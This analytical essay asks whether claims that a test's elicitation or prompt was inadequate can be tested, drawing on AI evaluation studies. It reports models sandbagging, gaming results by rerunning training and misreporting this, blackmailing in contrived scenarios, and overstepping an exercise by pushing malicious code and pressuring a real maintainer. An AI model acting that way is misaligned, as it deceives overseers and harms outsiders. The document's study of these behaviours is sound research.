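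If the threat is a person who misuses the model, the answer depends on how the testers' labour and skill compare with the attackers'. Clymer imagines 100 full-time contractors who try to get dangerous help from a model. They are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists are likely to fail too. Barnett and Thiergart agree that such an argument could work in principle, especially if the testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. But they doubt that current tests are thorough enough, and think testers might not be able to match a hostile government.

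The result also applies only while the conditions stay the same, and somebody may publish a better scaffold a year after the test. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test from time to time and withdraw the model if necessary. Once people can download a model, the developer can't take it back, and no team of contractors can test everything that researchers around the world might try.

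It is harder to limit the risk from a model that acts on its own, because there is no human attacker to use as a standard. The developer has to show that the model wasn't held back in the test by something that would be absent later. A model might do badly because its training made it reluctant to do harm, or because it imitated a person's approach to the task even though it had a better one.

Clymer considers two ways of dealing with this. In the first, which takes fewer resources, testers prompt a version of the model that the developer has trained to help with any request. This works only if the developer has listed the important reasons the model might underperform, the training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely. In the second, testers train the model on tasks like those in the test. This works only if whatever holds the model back in the test also appears in the training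 tasks, the training penalises it, and the penalty removes it.

Each of these conditions can fail for ordinary reasons. Experts' time is expensive, so the testers may have too few examples to train on. Human examples may also teach the model a worse method. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so an agent that learned to work like the experts might do worse. Clymer concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question". That seems right, so testers who say they tried hard and critics who say no one can ever be sure both need evidence about the particular test.

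### Who should have to justify the assumption?

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behavior, uses the term "evals gap" for the difference between the tests that important decisions require and the tests that exist. This is broader than the elicitation gap. Some necessary tests don't exist yet, others cover only a few of the ways a model could cause harm, and some contain errors. One widely used programming test included many problems that nobody could have solved from the information given.

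Apollo compares elicitation to the search for prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers look for such prompts before release, but users still tend to find one within hours or days. A few testers with limited time are trying to predict what a very large number of people will discover. Apollo is optimistic that more money, people and research would close the gap, if the aim is a well-founded estimate of probability. Nobody should expect proof that a model will never do something under any future method.

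Barnett and Thiergart propose that a developer that relies on tests to argue that its model is safe must publish the assumptions behind that argument and justify each one, including the assumption that the tests adequately elicited the model's abilities. Independent experts would review the justifications. Where the risk is high, development should stop unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

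The requirement to list assumptions is easy to meet and would improve almost any report. The rule about stopping is much more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify assuming full elicitation for a model that acts on its own. If that is so, their rule would stop the development of high-risk models however badly those models did in the tests. One can defend such a rule as cautious, but under it the tests can only count against a model.

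Riegler and colleagues reach a more moderate conclusion from a similar premise. They argue that a developer's test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because it measures what the developer's prompts, scaffold and training brought out, and somebody with a better scaffold or more computing power may get more. They conclude that the developer should publish the result as a lower bound, describe the test conditions, and monitor how people use the model where it can. It should test most thoroughly before releasing a model for download, and independent testers should have the resources to try what the developer could not. Riegler and colleagues mostly criticise the policy of restricting access to single models, but they admit that this is the best argument for that policy.

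A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, but it doesn't show how much higher the true ability is. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% on buffer overflows was far below what it could do, while another model's score might be only one point too low.

### Could anything refute "it may still be dangerous"?

One objection is that, by this reasoning, no test result could refute the claim that a model may be dangerous. If testers find a dangerous ability, the model is dangerous, and if they find nothing, a critic can say that they didn't try hard enough.

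Barnett and Thiergart come close to this position. They write that there are "no principled methods to tell whether capabilities are being optimally elicited", and that a model that failed might succeed with further training, new scaffolds or new ways of using it. But a critic who allows unlimited further training is talking about a different model from the one tested.

Still, their position is partly open to evidence. For misuse, they accept that a test could support a claim of safety if the testers were clearly better than the attackers, which readers can check by looking at the testers' skill, time and access. They also claim only that a null result "does not on its own provide strong evidence". It can still be strong evidence when combined with good reasons to think that the elicitation was adequate.

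Often the critic is objecting only to the test, and the testers can respond by improving it. METR's doubts about o1-preview were of this kind, because scores were still rising with small improvements to the scaffold and many failures looked fixable. METR would have lost these reasons for doubt if further work had stopped raising the scores and the failures had turned out not to be fixable. Evaluators also don't always fall back on the possibility of better elicitation. METR, for example, was willing to use rough upper bounds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

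The hardest version of the excuse to test is that the model recognised the test and underperformed on purpose. Better prompts and bigger budgets don't rule this out, because a model that was hiding an ability could keep hiding it, and its failures might look like real ones. A critic who suggests this should therefore have some evidence besides the low score.

### Two attempts to automate AI research

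Recent tests of whether models can do AI research on their own show how blaming the prompt works in practice. Developers take this ability seriously because a model that could improve its successors might speed up AI progress beyond anyone's control. Two studies in 2026 found that models could not yet do such research on their own.

In the first, researchers at Princeton University and their colleagues gave an agent the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked it to do the research itself. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by the publisher of *Nature*, describes the results. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of credit for each question. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on technical errors, but it settled on a hypothesis too early and did not go back when its method failed. The researchers who wrote the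 original papers gave its work two out of six points on one question and one on the other.

Some experts blamed the scaffold and said that one with tighter controls would solve part of the problem. Their evidence was not only the low marks, since the agent also left much of its time and computing unused. Girit and colleagues found the same tendency in a very different task. The excuse can also be tested, because it implies that an agent will get better marks if its scaffold makes it use its whole budget and reconsider failed ideas. The Princeton team is still improving the scaffold, so there should be an answer. The marks also have a weakness, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

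The second study is harder to explain away. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. In the human method, SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on the chips that developers use for training. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had to find a new method that beat a strong existing one, and Epoch compared the improvement with SDPO's.

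GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure was 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Even that smaller improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own reports were more favourable. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs to get a higher score by luck. In its working, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's report did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Testers who trusted these reports would have recorded a success, so careless testing can also make a model look more capable than it is.

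Lack of the right idea can't fully explain the models' failure, because they also had trouble carrying out an idea they already had. Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, which is much more help than the hint a critic might say the models needed. It also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably been trained on the paper. None of the three matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 began to build it but stopped after several disappointing experiments.

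The models also probably weren't hiding their ability, since they reran experiments to raise their scores.

A fault in the scaffold is a more plausible explanation. The models spent some of their computing on runs that taught them nothing, and a scaffold that prevented this would leave more for real experiments. Because this claim names a specific fault, anyone with 3,000 hours of computing can test it. If Fable 5 still fails when the scaffold stops it from repeating runs, the critic has to find another fault, and each fault that testers remove without changing the result makes the next one less believable.

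Epoch's result is strong evidence that neither model, working alone with that budget and scaffold, could match SDPO, but it isn't strong evidence that the models are worse than human researchers in general. SDPO was a published success, and most people who try to invent a training method presumably fail too. A model might also do better on a different method.

The same models can do closely related work. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set a new record at training a small image-recognition program as fast as possible, a task with a precise score to improve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's model carried out the later stages of another model's training from a rather vague instruction. Neither result contradicts Epoch's, because a model can speed up a program or apply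 known training methods without being able to invent a method as good as SDPO. Given these results, a developer could reasonably conclude from the failure that these models cannot invent a training method like SDPO under these conditions, but not that they cannot speed up AI research.

The finding will also go out of date quickly. Owen and Bye expect AI to improve fast, and they plan to expand and repeat the experiment. Epoch can't reuse the same test on newer models, because those models have already learned about SDPO, so each round needs a human discovery too recent for the models to have seen.

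## Is the safety evaluator making the same move as the vendor?

Someone who doubts a reassuring safety test rejects the same assumption as a vendor who blames the prompt. The doubter may be an outside critic or the evaluator itself, as when METR declined to put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. The table compares the seller of the lease program with the critic of the hacking test.

| | Seller of the lease program | Critic of the hacking test |
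|---|---|---|
| Protected claim | The program summarises leases reliably | The model may have a dangerous hacking skill |
| Unwelcome result | Nine of forty summaries omit the termination clause | The model completes none of fifty practice break-ins |
| Adequacy assumption given up | The customer's prompt was good enough | The testers' elicitation was good enough |
| Who gains if others accept the reply | The seller, who keeps the sale | Possible victims, if the skill exists, and the critic's reputation |
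| Who can run a better test | The seller, who controls the product and can see what customers type | The developer, and any outsiders to whom it gives enough access |
| What would settle it | A count of omissions in a random sample of customers' requests | One genuine break-in, or failures by teams at least as good as the likely attackers |

The vendor's and the safety evaluator's replies are both cases of Duhem's problem, so each can keep their claim without contradiction by giving up the assumption that the prompt was adequate. Anyone who rejects the vendor's reply only because it gives up that assumption has to reject the evaluator's reply too.

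Enthusiasts have to be consistent too. Someone who tells every disappointed user that a failure only proves the prompt was bad can't treat fifty failed jailbreak attempts as proof that a model is harmless. A company also can't tell customers that better prompts would get far more out of its model while assuring regulators that testing with a two-line prompt revealed the model's limits.

But the seller and the critic are defending different kinds of claim. If a better prompt works, one genuine break-in proves the critic's claim that the model can be broken into, while one complete summary doesn't prove the seller's claim that the model is reliable. The critic would be in the seller's position only if they made a stronger claim, such as that criminals will often succeed with the model.

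### Do the other differences hold?

High stakes have no bearing on whether the prompt was actually bad, although people often defend the safety critic by pointing to the harm that could come from being wrong. A bad summary costs a property firm money, whereas a model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers could kill patients. But a vendor's product can also endanger lives, as when a company sells a chatbot that tells someone with a bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room. In both settings, the more harmful mistake is usually to rely on an unsupported reassurance that the product works or that the model is harmless. High stakes are therefore a reason to take the safety critic seriously and to be stricter with a medical vendor.

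The seller and an outside critic also differ in their access to the system. The seller can read the hidden instructions and rerun a failed request within minutes, while the critic may have no version of the model without safeguards and no money for thousands of attempts. Failing to run a better test is more suspicious in someone who easily could. But this doesn't separate the two arguments themselves, because a developer that doubts its own safety test has as much access as any seller.

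The burden of proof falls on the company in both cases. The seller wants money based on a claim, and a developer that releases a model because tests found nothing wants the public to accept a risk based on a claim. A critic can simply say that the question is open, but takes on a burden of proof by also saying that the model is dangerous. A rule about the burden of proof determines who pays for the next test and what happens in the meantime, but it can't make a poor test informative.

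Later evidence favors the critic, up to a point. Better scaffolds produced jumps in score, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two 2026 studies of larger computing budgets. One, with the security company Irregular, found that models succeeded more often on hacking tasks when they could generate more text. The other found that raising the usual limits on computing changed the measured ability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and the apparent speed of progress.

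So we can reasonably expect a standard test to underestimate a model somewhat, but that doesn't show that any particular model that failed has the dangerous skill. Corrections can also lower a score. UK AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, and a model that cheats may score higher than its skill warrants.

Vendors have also had claims confirmed, but mostly claims about capability. In the legal-research case, the product Thomson Reuters recommended was more accurate but still not reliable.

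### Believing and taking precautions

It can be right to guard against a danger that probably doesn't exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model could seriously help attackers. If it could, releasing it without extra safeguards would cause $2 billion of damage. Safeguards would cost $20 million and prevent 80% of the damage.

Without the safeguards, the expected damage is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. With them, it falls to $20 million, and their $20 million cost brings the total to $40 million. The developer should therefore pay for the safeguards, even though there is a 95% chance that the model lacks the ability and the money will be wasted. The developer can truthfully say both that the model is probably harmless and that releasing it without safeguards would be reckless.

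This argument still depends on evidence. The safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $1.6 billion of damage, so they are worth buying only if the probability that the model has the ability is above 1.25%. Suppose the model fails a test whose elicitation had a 0.5 chance of being adequate. By Strevens's formula, the probability falls from 5% to 2.6%, so the developer should keep the safeguards. If the elicitation had a 0.9 chance of being adequate, the probability falls to 0.5%, and the developer can do without them. The failed test changes the decision only if the elicitation had at least a 76% chance of being adequate. That gives the developer a reason to pay for good elicitation, since it would still have to pay for the safeguards after a weak test.

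A critic can abuse this reasoning by inflating the estimated damage. If the damage were $2 trillion, the same safeguards would be worth buying at a probability of about one in 80,000, and hardly any test could show that the probability is that low. The case for the precaution would then be as hard to refute with evidence as the seller's bare excuse. A critic who relies on such a figure should have to defend it and explain why this unlikely disaster deserves the money more than others do.

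The seller can't use high stakes in this way. Suppose a missed termination clause costs the property firm $10,000 on average, and each automatic summary saves $200 of a clerk's time. Relying on the summaries saves money only if fewer than 2% of them omit the clause. The firm found omissions in 22.5%, which would cost it an average of $2,250 per lease, and even a 5% rate would cost $500. Raising the stakes would lower the omission rate the firm could accept, but it wouldn't make the program more reliable.

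A large possible gain could justify trying a program that probably doesn't work, just as it can justify a risky investment. A seller could fairly say, "There is a 5% chance that this will save you a fortune." That is a reason for a cheap trial, but the seller still couldn't advertise the program as reliable.

### Do developers try harder when they want a high score?

A developer wants its model to score high on the benchmarks it publishes at launch and low on tests for dangerous abilities, so one would expect it to put more work into eliciting strong performance on the benchmarks. Published documents support part of this suspicion. One example is OpenAI's admission about simple scaffolds in its system card for o1.

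If a developer admits that it put limited effort into a safety test, that doesn't prove it put more into its launch benchmarks. To show a difference in effort, somebody would have to compare the scaffolds, number of attempts and computing power used for both sets of scores, for the same model and preferably on similar tasks. The reason for the limited effort may also be more innocent, because UK AISI describes limits on computing as standard in tests of agents, and developers may be following a common practice that saves money.

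Developers mostly answer the suspicion by disclosing the weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The limitations it lists include the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. This is more useful than a general caution because it names two assumptions that outsiders can try to check. It doesn't show how hard the company tried to prove itself wrong.

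Developers do some things that make a high danger score more likely. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026 without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases, and later studied the full written reasoning of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that wanted only low scores would have had reason to refuse both.

Safety researchers have incentives too. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that people who sincerely fear powerful AI may read too much into signs of bad behavior, and that many of the papers reporting it come from a small, close community. They add that the press reports such findings with great fanfare. All of them worked at UK AISI, so the criticism came from inside the field.

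### Blaming a contrived prompt

People also blame the prompt when a model behaves badly in a safety test. They are usually defending the claim that the model behaves well in ordinary use, and they do so by rejecting the assumption that the test was realistic. UK AISI considers this kind of test much harder than a test of ability, because testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave given the chance.

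The best-known dispute is about blackmail. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described tests of 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company and had instructions to serve American interests. It learned that an executive with different goals was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

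The researchers had deliberately closed off the alternatives. They invented emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. Fortune (2025) called an earlier version of the test "fictional and highly contrived" but still found the result informative.

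Summerfield and colleagues compare research of this kind with the attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed hours of video of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues think the blackmail scenario may likewise have prompted the behavior researchers were looking for. They add that much of the alarm comes from the scenario's story. A model told to recommend one dessert but informed that another is better might also waver between them, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. They also compare a model to an actor, since we learn little about how actors behave at home by watching them play gangsters on stage.

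Critics are right that the 96% blackmail rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in real offices, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behavior in real use. But a contrived scenario can still refute the claim that safety training reliably prevents blackmail, because a reliable safeguard should work in unusual situations too. The better objection is that a model that is only continuing a story may not do the same thing when it isn't acting.

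When Anthropic's researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models did not misbehave, so the affair alone was not enough to cause the misbehavior. But this comparison kept the artificial office, so it could not show whether the artificiality affected the models' behavior.

In another experiment, the researchers told Claude to judge whether it was in a test before taking any action. It misbehaved more when it said the situation was real, which is the opposite of what we would expect under the acting explanation. This too is weak evidence, because they did not control which answer Claude gave. Whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

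The wording of a scenario can hide bad behavior as well as produce it. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone under the original prompt, but it did in 12% of runs after a small addition. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends tests like Anthropic's but calls for a way to measure how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own. People could then compare testers' prompts with the ones businesses write.

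### The October 2026 replay

A stronger test of the excuse is to change what the model knows about its situation and see whether it behaves differently. UK AISI did this after an incident in its own hacking tests. In July 2026 it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute uses such permissive conditions to find out what models could do if misused.

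Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

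There were good reasons to blame the test. Cyber Daily reports that UK AISI admitted a configuration error had left the exercise without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had also assumed they did not need to forbid social engineering (tricking people to gain access). In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" such agents.

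The most important excuse was that the model had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. It called them "personas" in its notes. If that mistake explained the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in a simulation. During a long task, software replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. The model resumed its task from the edited summary, while another program without internet access made up the results of its actions.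 They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.

The information did not change what Mythos 5 did. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, counting those in which it only took steps to prepare one. That result puts the true rate above 88% at 95% confidence. The additions did change the model's answers when the researchers questioned it separately, so it had not simply overlooked them. Once the summary included about four, it answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

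When the researchers also added a section explicitly banning attacks, the model continued in only 3 of 25 trials. The lack of a ban is therefore a much better excuse for the model's behavior than the mistaken belief. It is still a poor defense, since operators will often fail to forbid things they never imagined a model would do. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such a ban would normally appear in the operator's or user's instructions, and it might work better there than in a summary.

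Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which the prompt was more clearly at fault. The prompt for those tests stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it broke into outsiders' systems. The false statement was in the prompt before anything went wrong, so blaming the prompt has independent support here that a bare complaint about prompting lacks.

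Mythos 5's explanations in the replay resemble the theories that Popper objected to. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that he was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. In one, Mythos 5 treated the year being 2026 as a sign that the world was invented, although Anthropic had deployed it that June. In another, it took agreement between independent sources as a sign of a very good simulation. Every invalid argument the researchers found favored the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

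A defender could repeat the excuse about the replay, which really was a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios to see whether the problem went beyond one faulty exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Each scenario began with notes about failed attempts at the task, so some of the original pressure remained.

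The excuse is strongest for GPT-6 Astra, which in 89% of runs stated in its reasoning that its tools' results were fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10%. Even a sincere mistake about being in a simulation should give outsiders little reassurance, because models sometimes make the same mistake in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that signs of this mistake appeared in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

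Good behavior in these tests needs the same scrutiny. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but when it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack when attacking is easier. Claude Opus 5.5 never delivered one either, and mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognize a test of their conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or this awareness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, so its bad result is easier to trust than the newer models' good results.

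## What would make such claims testable?

Testers who want to show that their elicitation was good enough face a circular problem. Good elicitation brings out an ability if the model has it, so to know whether theirs was good, they would need to know whether the model has the ability, which is what the test was meant to find out. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem in *Changing Order* (1985) and called it the experimenter's regress.

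His main example was the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built their own bars and found nothing. Either Weber's detector was recording noise or theirs were not good enough. They couldn't settle this by checking which detectors gave the right answer, because nobody knew the right answer. Collins also studied people building a powerful type of laser, who never had this problem because they could check whether a laser worked by seeing if it burned concrete.

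Anyone can see whether the lease program's summary contains the termination clause, just as anyone can see whether the laser works. A completed break-in is equally easy to recognise. The circularity arises when the model fails the hacking test, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have failed to find it.

Weber's critics tried to escape the circle by calibration. They sent artificial pulses of known energy into the bars and found that Weber's way of processing the data was worse than theirs at picking out the pulses. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might not look like the artificial pulses. Collins concluded that calibration assumes that the artificial signal resembles the real one. The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin answered in 1994 that the critics still had good reasons for rejecting Weber's result, because they had also processed their data in Weber's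 way and found nothing. Testers of language models can also calibrate their methods, but they then face Weber's objection.

### Hiding an ability to see who finds it

Calibrating an elicitation method requires a positive control, which is a test of the method on a model known to have an ability that ordinary prompts do not reveal. If ordinary prompts did reveal it, finding the ability would not show that the method works. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The password can be used to confirm that the ability is there before testers try to bring it out by other means.

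Further training was good at recovering the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one correct example was often enough to recover most of it, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on a weaker model's answers worked less well and often left the locked model far below what it could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened a test Anthropic had published that year, which looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by training it on examples from an earlier Claude. If testers had no good examples and could only reward right answers, the model had to produce some right answers first. In mathematics the locked model rarely did, and rewards recovered much less of its performance.

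In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods and hid abilities more thoroughly. They trained "circuit-broken" models, whose internal processing is disrupted whenever the password is missing. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered the circuit-broken models' ability to write code. They recommended further training wherever testers can use it.

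A study from November 2026 weakens the case for that advice. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tried several methods of eliciting abilities that had been hidden in three different ways. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that three Mistral models answered correctly after each method.

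| Method | Model instructed to do badly | Password-locked model | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 16 | 58 | 27 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 31 | 57 | 61 |
| Adding random noise to the model | 33 | 16 | 0 |
| Further training of the whole model | 68 | 28 | 58 |
| Further training of selected components | 71 | 52 | 57 |

Results can be safely compared only within a column, because the columns differ in more than how the ability was hidden. When the model was instructed to do badly, further training of the whole model did more than twice as well as either kind of prompting. On the password-locked model, it did half as well as prompting, and its results varied widely from run to run. The last row shows the method that Niyigaba and colleagues propose, which trains only the components whose links to related components weaken most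 when the model underperforms. It was never far behind the best method.

The poor result for further training on the password-locked model conflicts with what Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024. The two teams used different models, tasks and training, and any of these differences may explain the conflict. A recovery rate is therefore specific to a method and a planted ability, and a safety group that has tried its method on only one kind of planted model knows little about how well it would work on another.

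### When the testers don't know the answer

A positive control is more convincing if the testers don't know which models have a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, run at UK AISI with two partner organisations, on sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three didn't sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team could spend 160 hours of work trying to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

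The second team classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Prompting was particularly misleading because irrelevant additions, possibly including the Bible verses the team tried, could raise an honest model's score as much as a sandbagger's. One honest model was a small model padded to look like a large one. The team expected it to do better than it could, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious. This is an example of the experimenter's regress, because the testers judged the result by what they believed the model could do.

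Further training did much better. Training on a single correct example of a task brought out the full hidden performance of both sandbaggers, although for one of them the researchers established this only after the game. But it also raised an honest model's score by ten points on a set of science questions. At noughts and crosses, it raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the example.

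So testers also need controls that are known to lack the ability, to check that the method does not teach the skill it is supposed to find. For a safety group, teaching a model a skill is less dangerous than missing one it already has, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing hidden underperformance may be more practical than proving that it was there. A seller could not use the method in the same way, because the customer bought the program without the extra training it needs to summarise leases properly.

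### Do planted abilities resemble natural ones?

Weber's objection applies to every result so far. Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons a planted ability may be easier to find than a natural one. A password-locked model may follow one simple rule, while a natural ability may depend on the context in complicated ways. The developers also trained the locked model to be good at the task, which may make the skill easier to bring out. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples as for models locked afterwards.

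*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that if a model gives up its planted ability easily, a method's success on it shows only that the model was weak, and is no evidence that the method will work on more capable models. Its remedy is to plant abilities that resist both prompting and ordinary training. This makes the control more demanding, but it cannot show that natural abilities are hidden in the same way.

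Testers also cannot plant a skill that no model yet has, so before a new danger appears, they have to practise on a milder version of it. The control then shows that the method finds easy break-ins, and the group still has to argue that it would find harder ones too.

Even so, a measured rate is better than a guess. Suppose the safety group's method finds a planted hacking skill 80% of the time, and before testing its new model the group put the probability that it had such a skill at 0.10. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the skill, and the method would miss it in 20 of them. It would also find nothing in the 900 models without the skill. So if the method finds nothing, the probability that the model has the skill is 20 out of 920, or about 0.02. This is Strevens's formula with a measured rate in place of somebody's confidence in the prompt.

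The 80% figure is invented, and the real rate would be hard to establish. Taylor and colleagues made ten models in two games and say that this was too few to estimate a rate. If a group recovered the skill from eight of ten planted models, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the final probability anywhere from 0.06 to 0.003. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 80%, the group would have to recover the skill from fourteen out of fourteen planted models. If natural skills are only half as easy to find as planted ones, a method that finds 80% of planted skills would find 40% of natural ones, and the final probability would be 0.06. Researchers can now ask a critic who doubts the control how much harder natural skills are to find, and why.

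### Has the score stopped rising?

Testers can also increase the effort in steps on the model under test, record the score at each step and see whether it levels off. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* does this with the number of tokens an agent may use on a task. If the score is still rising when the testers stop, they have found only a lower bound on what the model can do.

On the institute's own hacking tasks, about 8% were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. One recent model could reliably do tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that take about four hours when it had 50 million. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which are probably the ones a safety group most wants to know about. But on a set of health questions, every model's scores levelled off within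 its usual budget. More computing seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

A stopping rule says in advance when the testers have done enough. They might double the budget until two doublings in a row bring no improvement. UK AISI is working on something similar, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". Its earlier summary, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, is vaguer. It calls for a baseline, a pilot study and a report of what failed as well as what worked. It also tells testers to exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, but doesn't explain how they would know they had done so.

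The rule needs a score that reflects partial progress. A model that completes no break-ins at any budget always scores zero, whether it lacks the skill or is one step short. Counting the steps completed within a long attack distinguishes these cases. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance kept rising as the computing budget grew, with no plateau.

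If the curve never levels off, the sensible stopping point is the largest budget a likely attacker could afford. The group should date that limit, because the same money buys more tokens every year.

A plateau shows only that more of the same effort does not help. The curve could be flat because the scaffold lacked the right tools or because the model was deliberately underperforming. Testers can therefore use a curve to answer the objection that they stopped too early, and a positive control to answer the objection that they used the wrong method.

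### Which failures can be fixed?

METR's guidelines on elicitation have testers read the failed runs and sort them, which takes less work than removing every weakness in the elicitation. A failure is "spurious" if a small fix would remove it on nearly any task, as when faulty software cuts off the end of the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. "Real" failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical point, have no obvious fix. METR also recognises tradeoffs, where a fix for one task may do harm on others. For example, a model that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens.

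The testers first work on a practice set of tasks and try to fix whatever goes wrong. On the final set, they may still correct spurious failures or count them as successes, but they leave the real ones alone. A failure should count as spurious only if an attentive person without special knowledge could notice and correct it, and if the model repeatedly errs in the same direction.

This makes "the elicitation was poor" a claim about particular runs that other people can read. It also gives the testers a good deal of discretion. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if its model completes five of fifty break-ins. The model completes two, and in six other runs it gives up with most of its budget unspent. If the testers call those six failures spurious and count them as successes, the score is eight and the safeguards are due, but if they call them real, the score stays at two. A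 developer that wants a low score therefore has a reason to classify failures as real.

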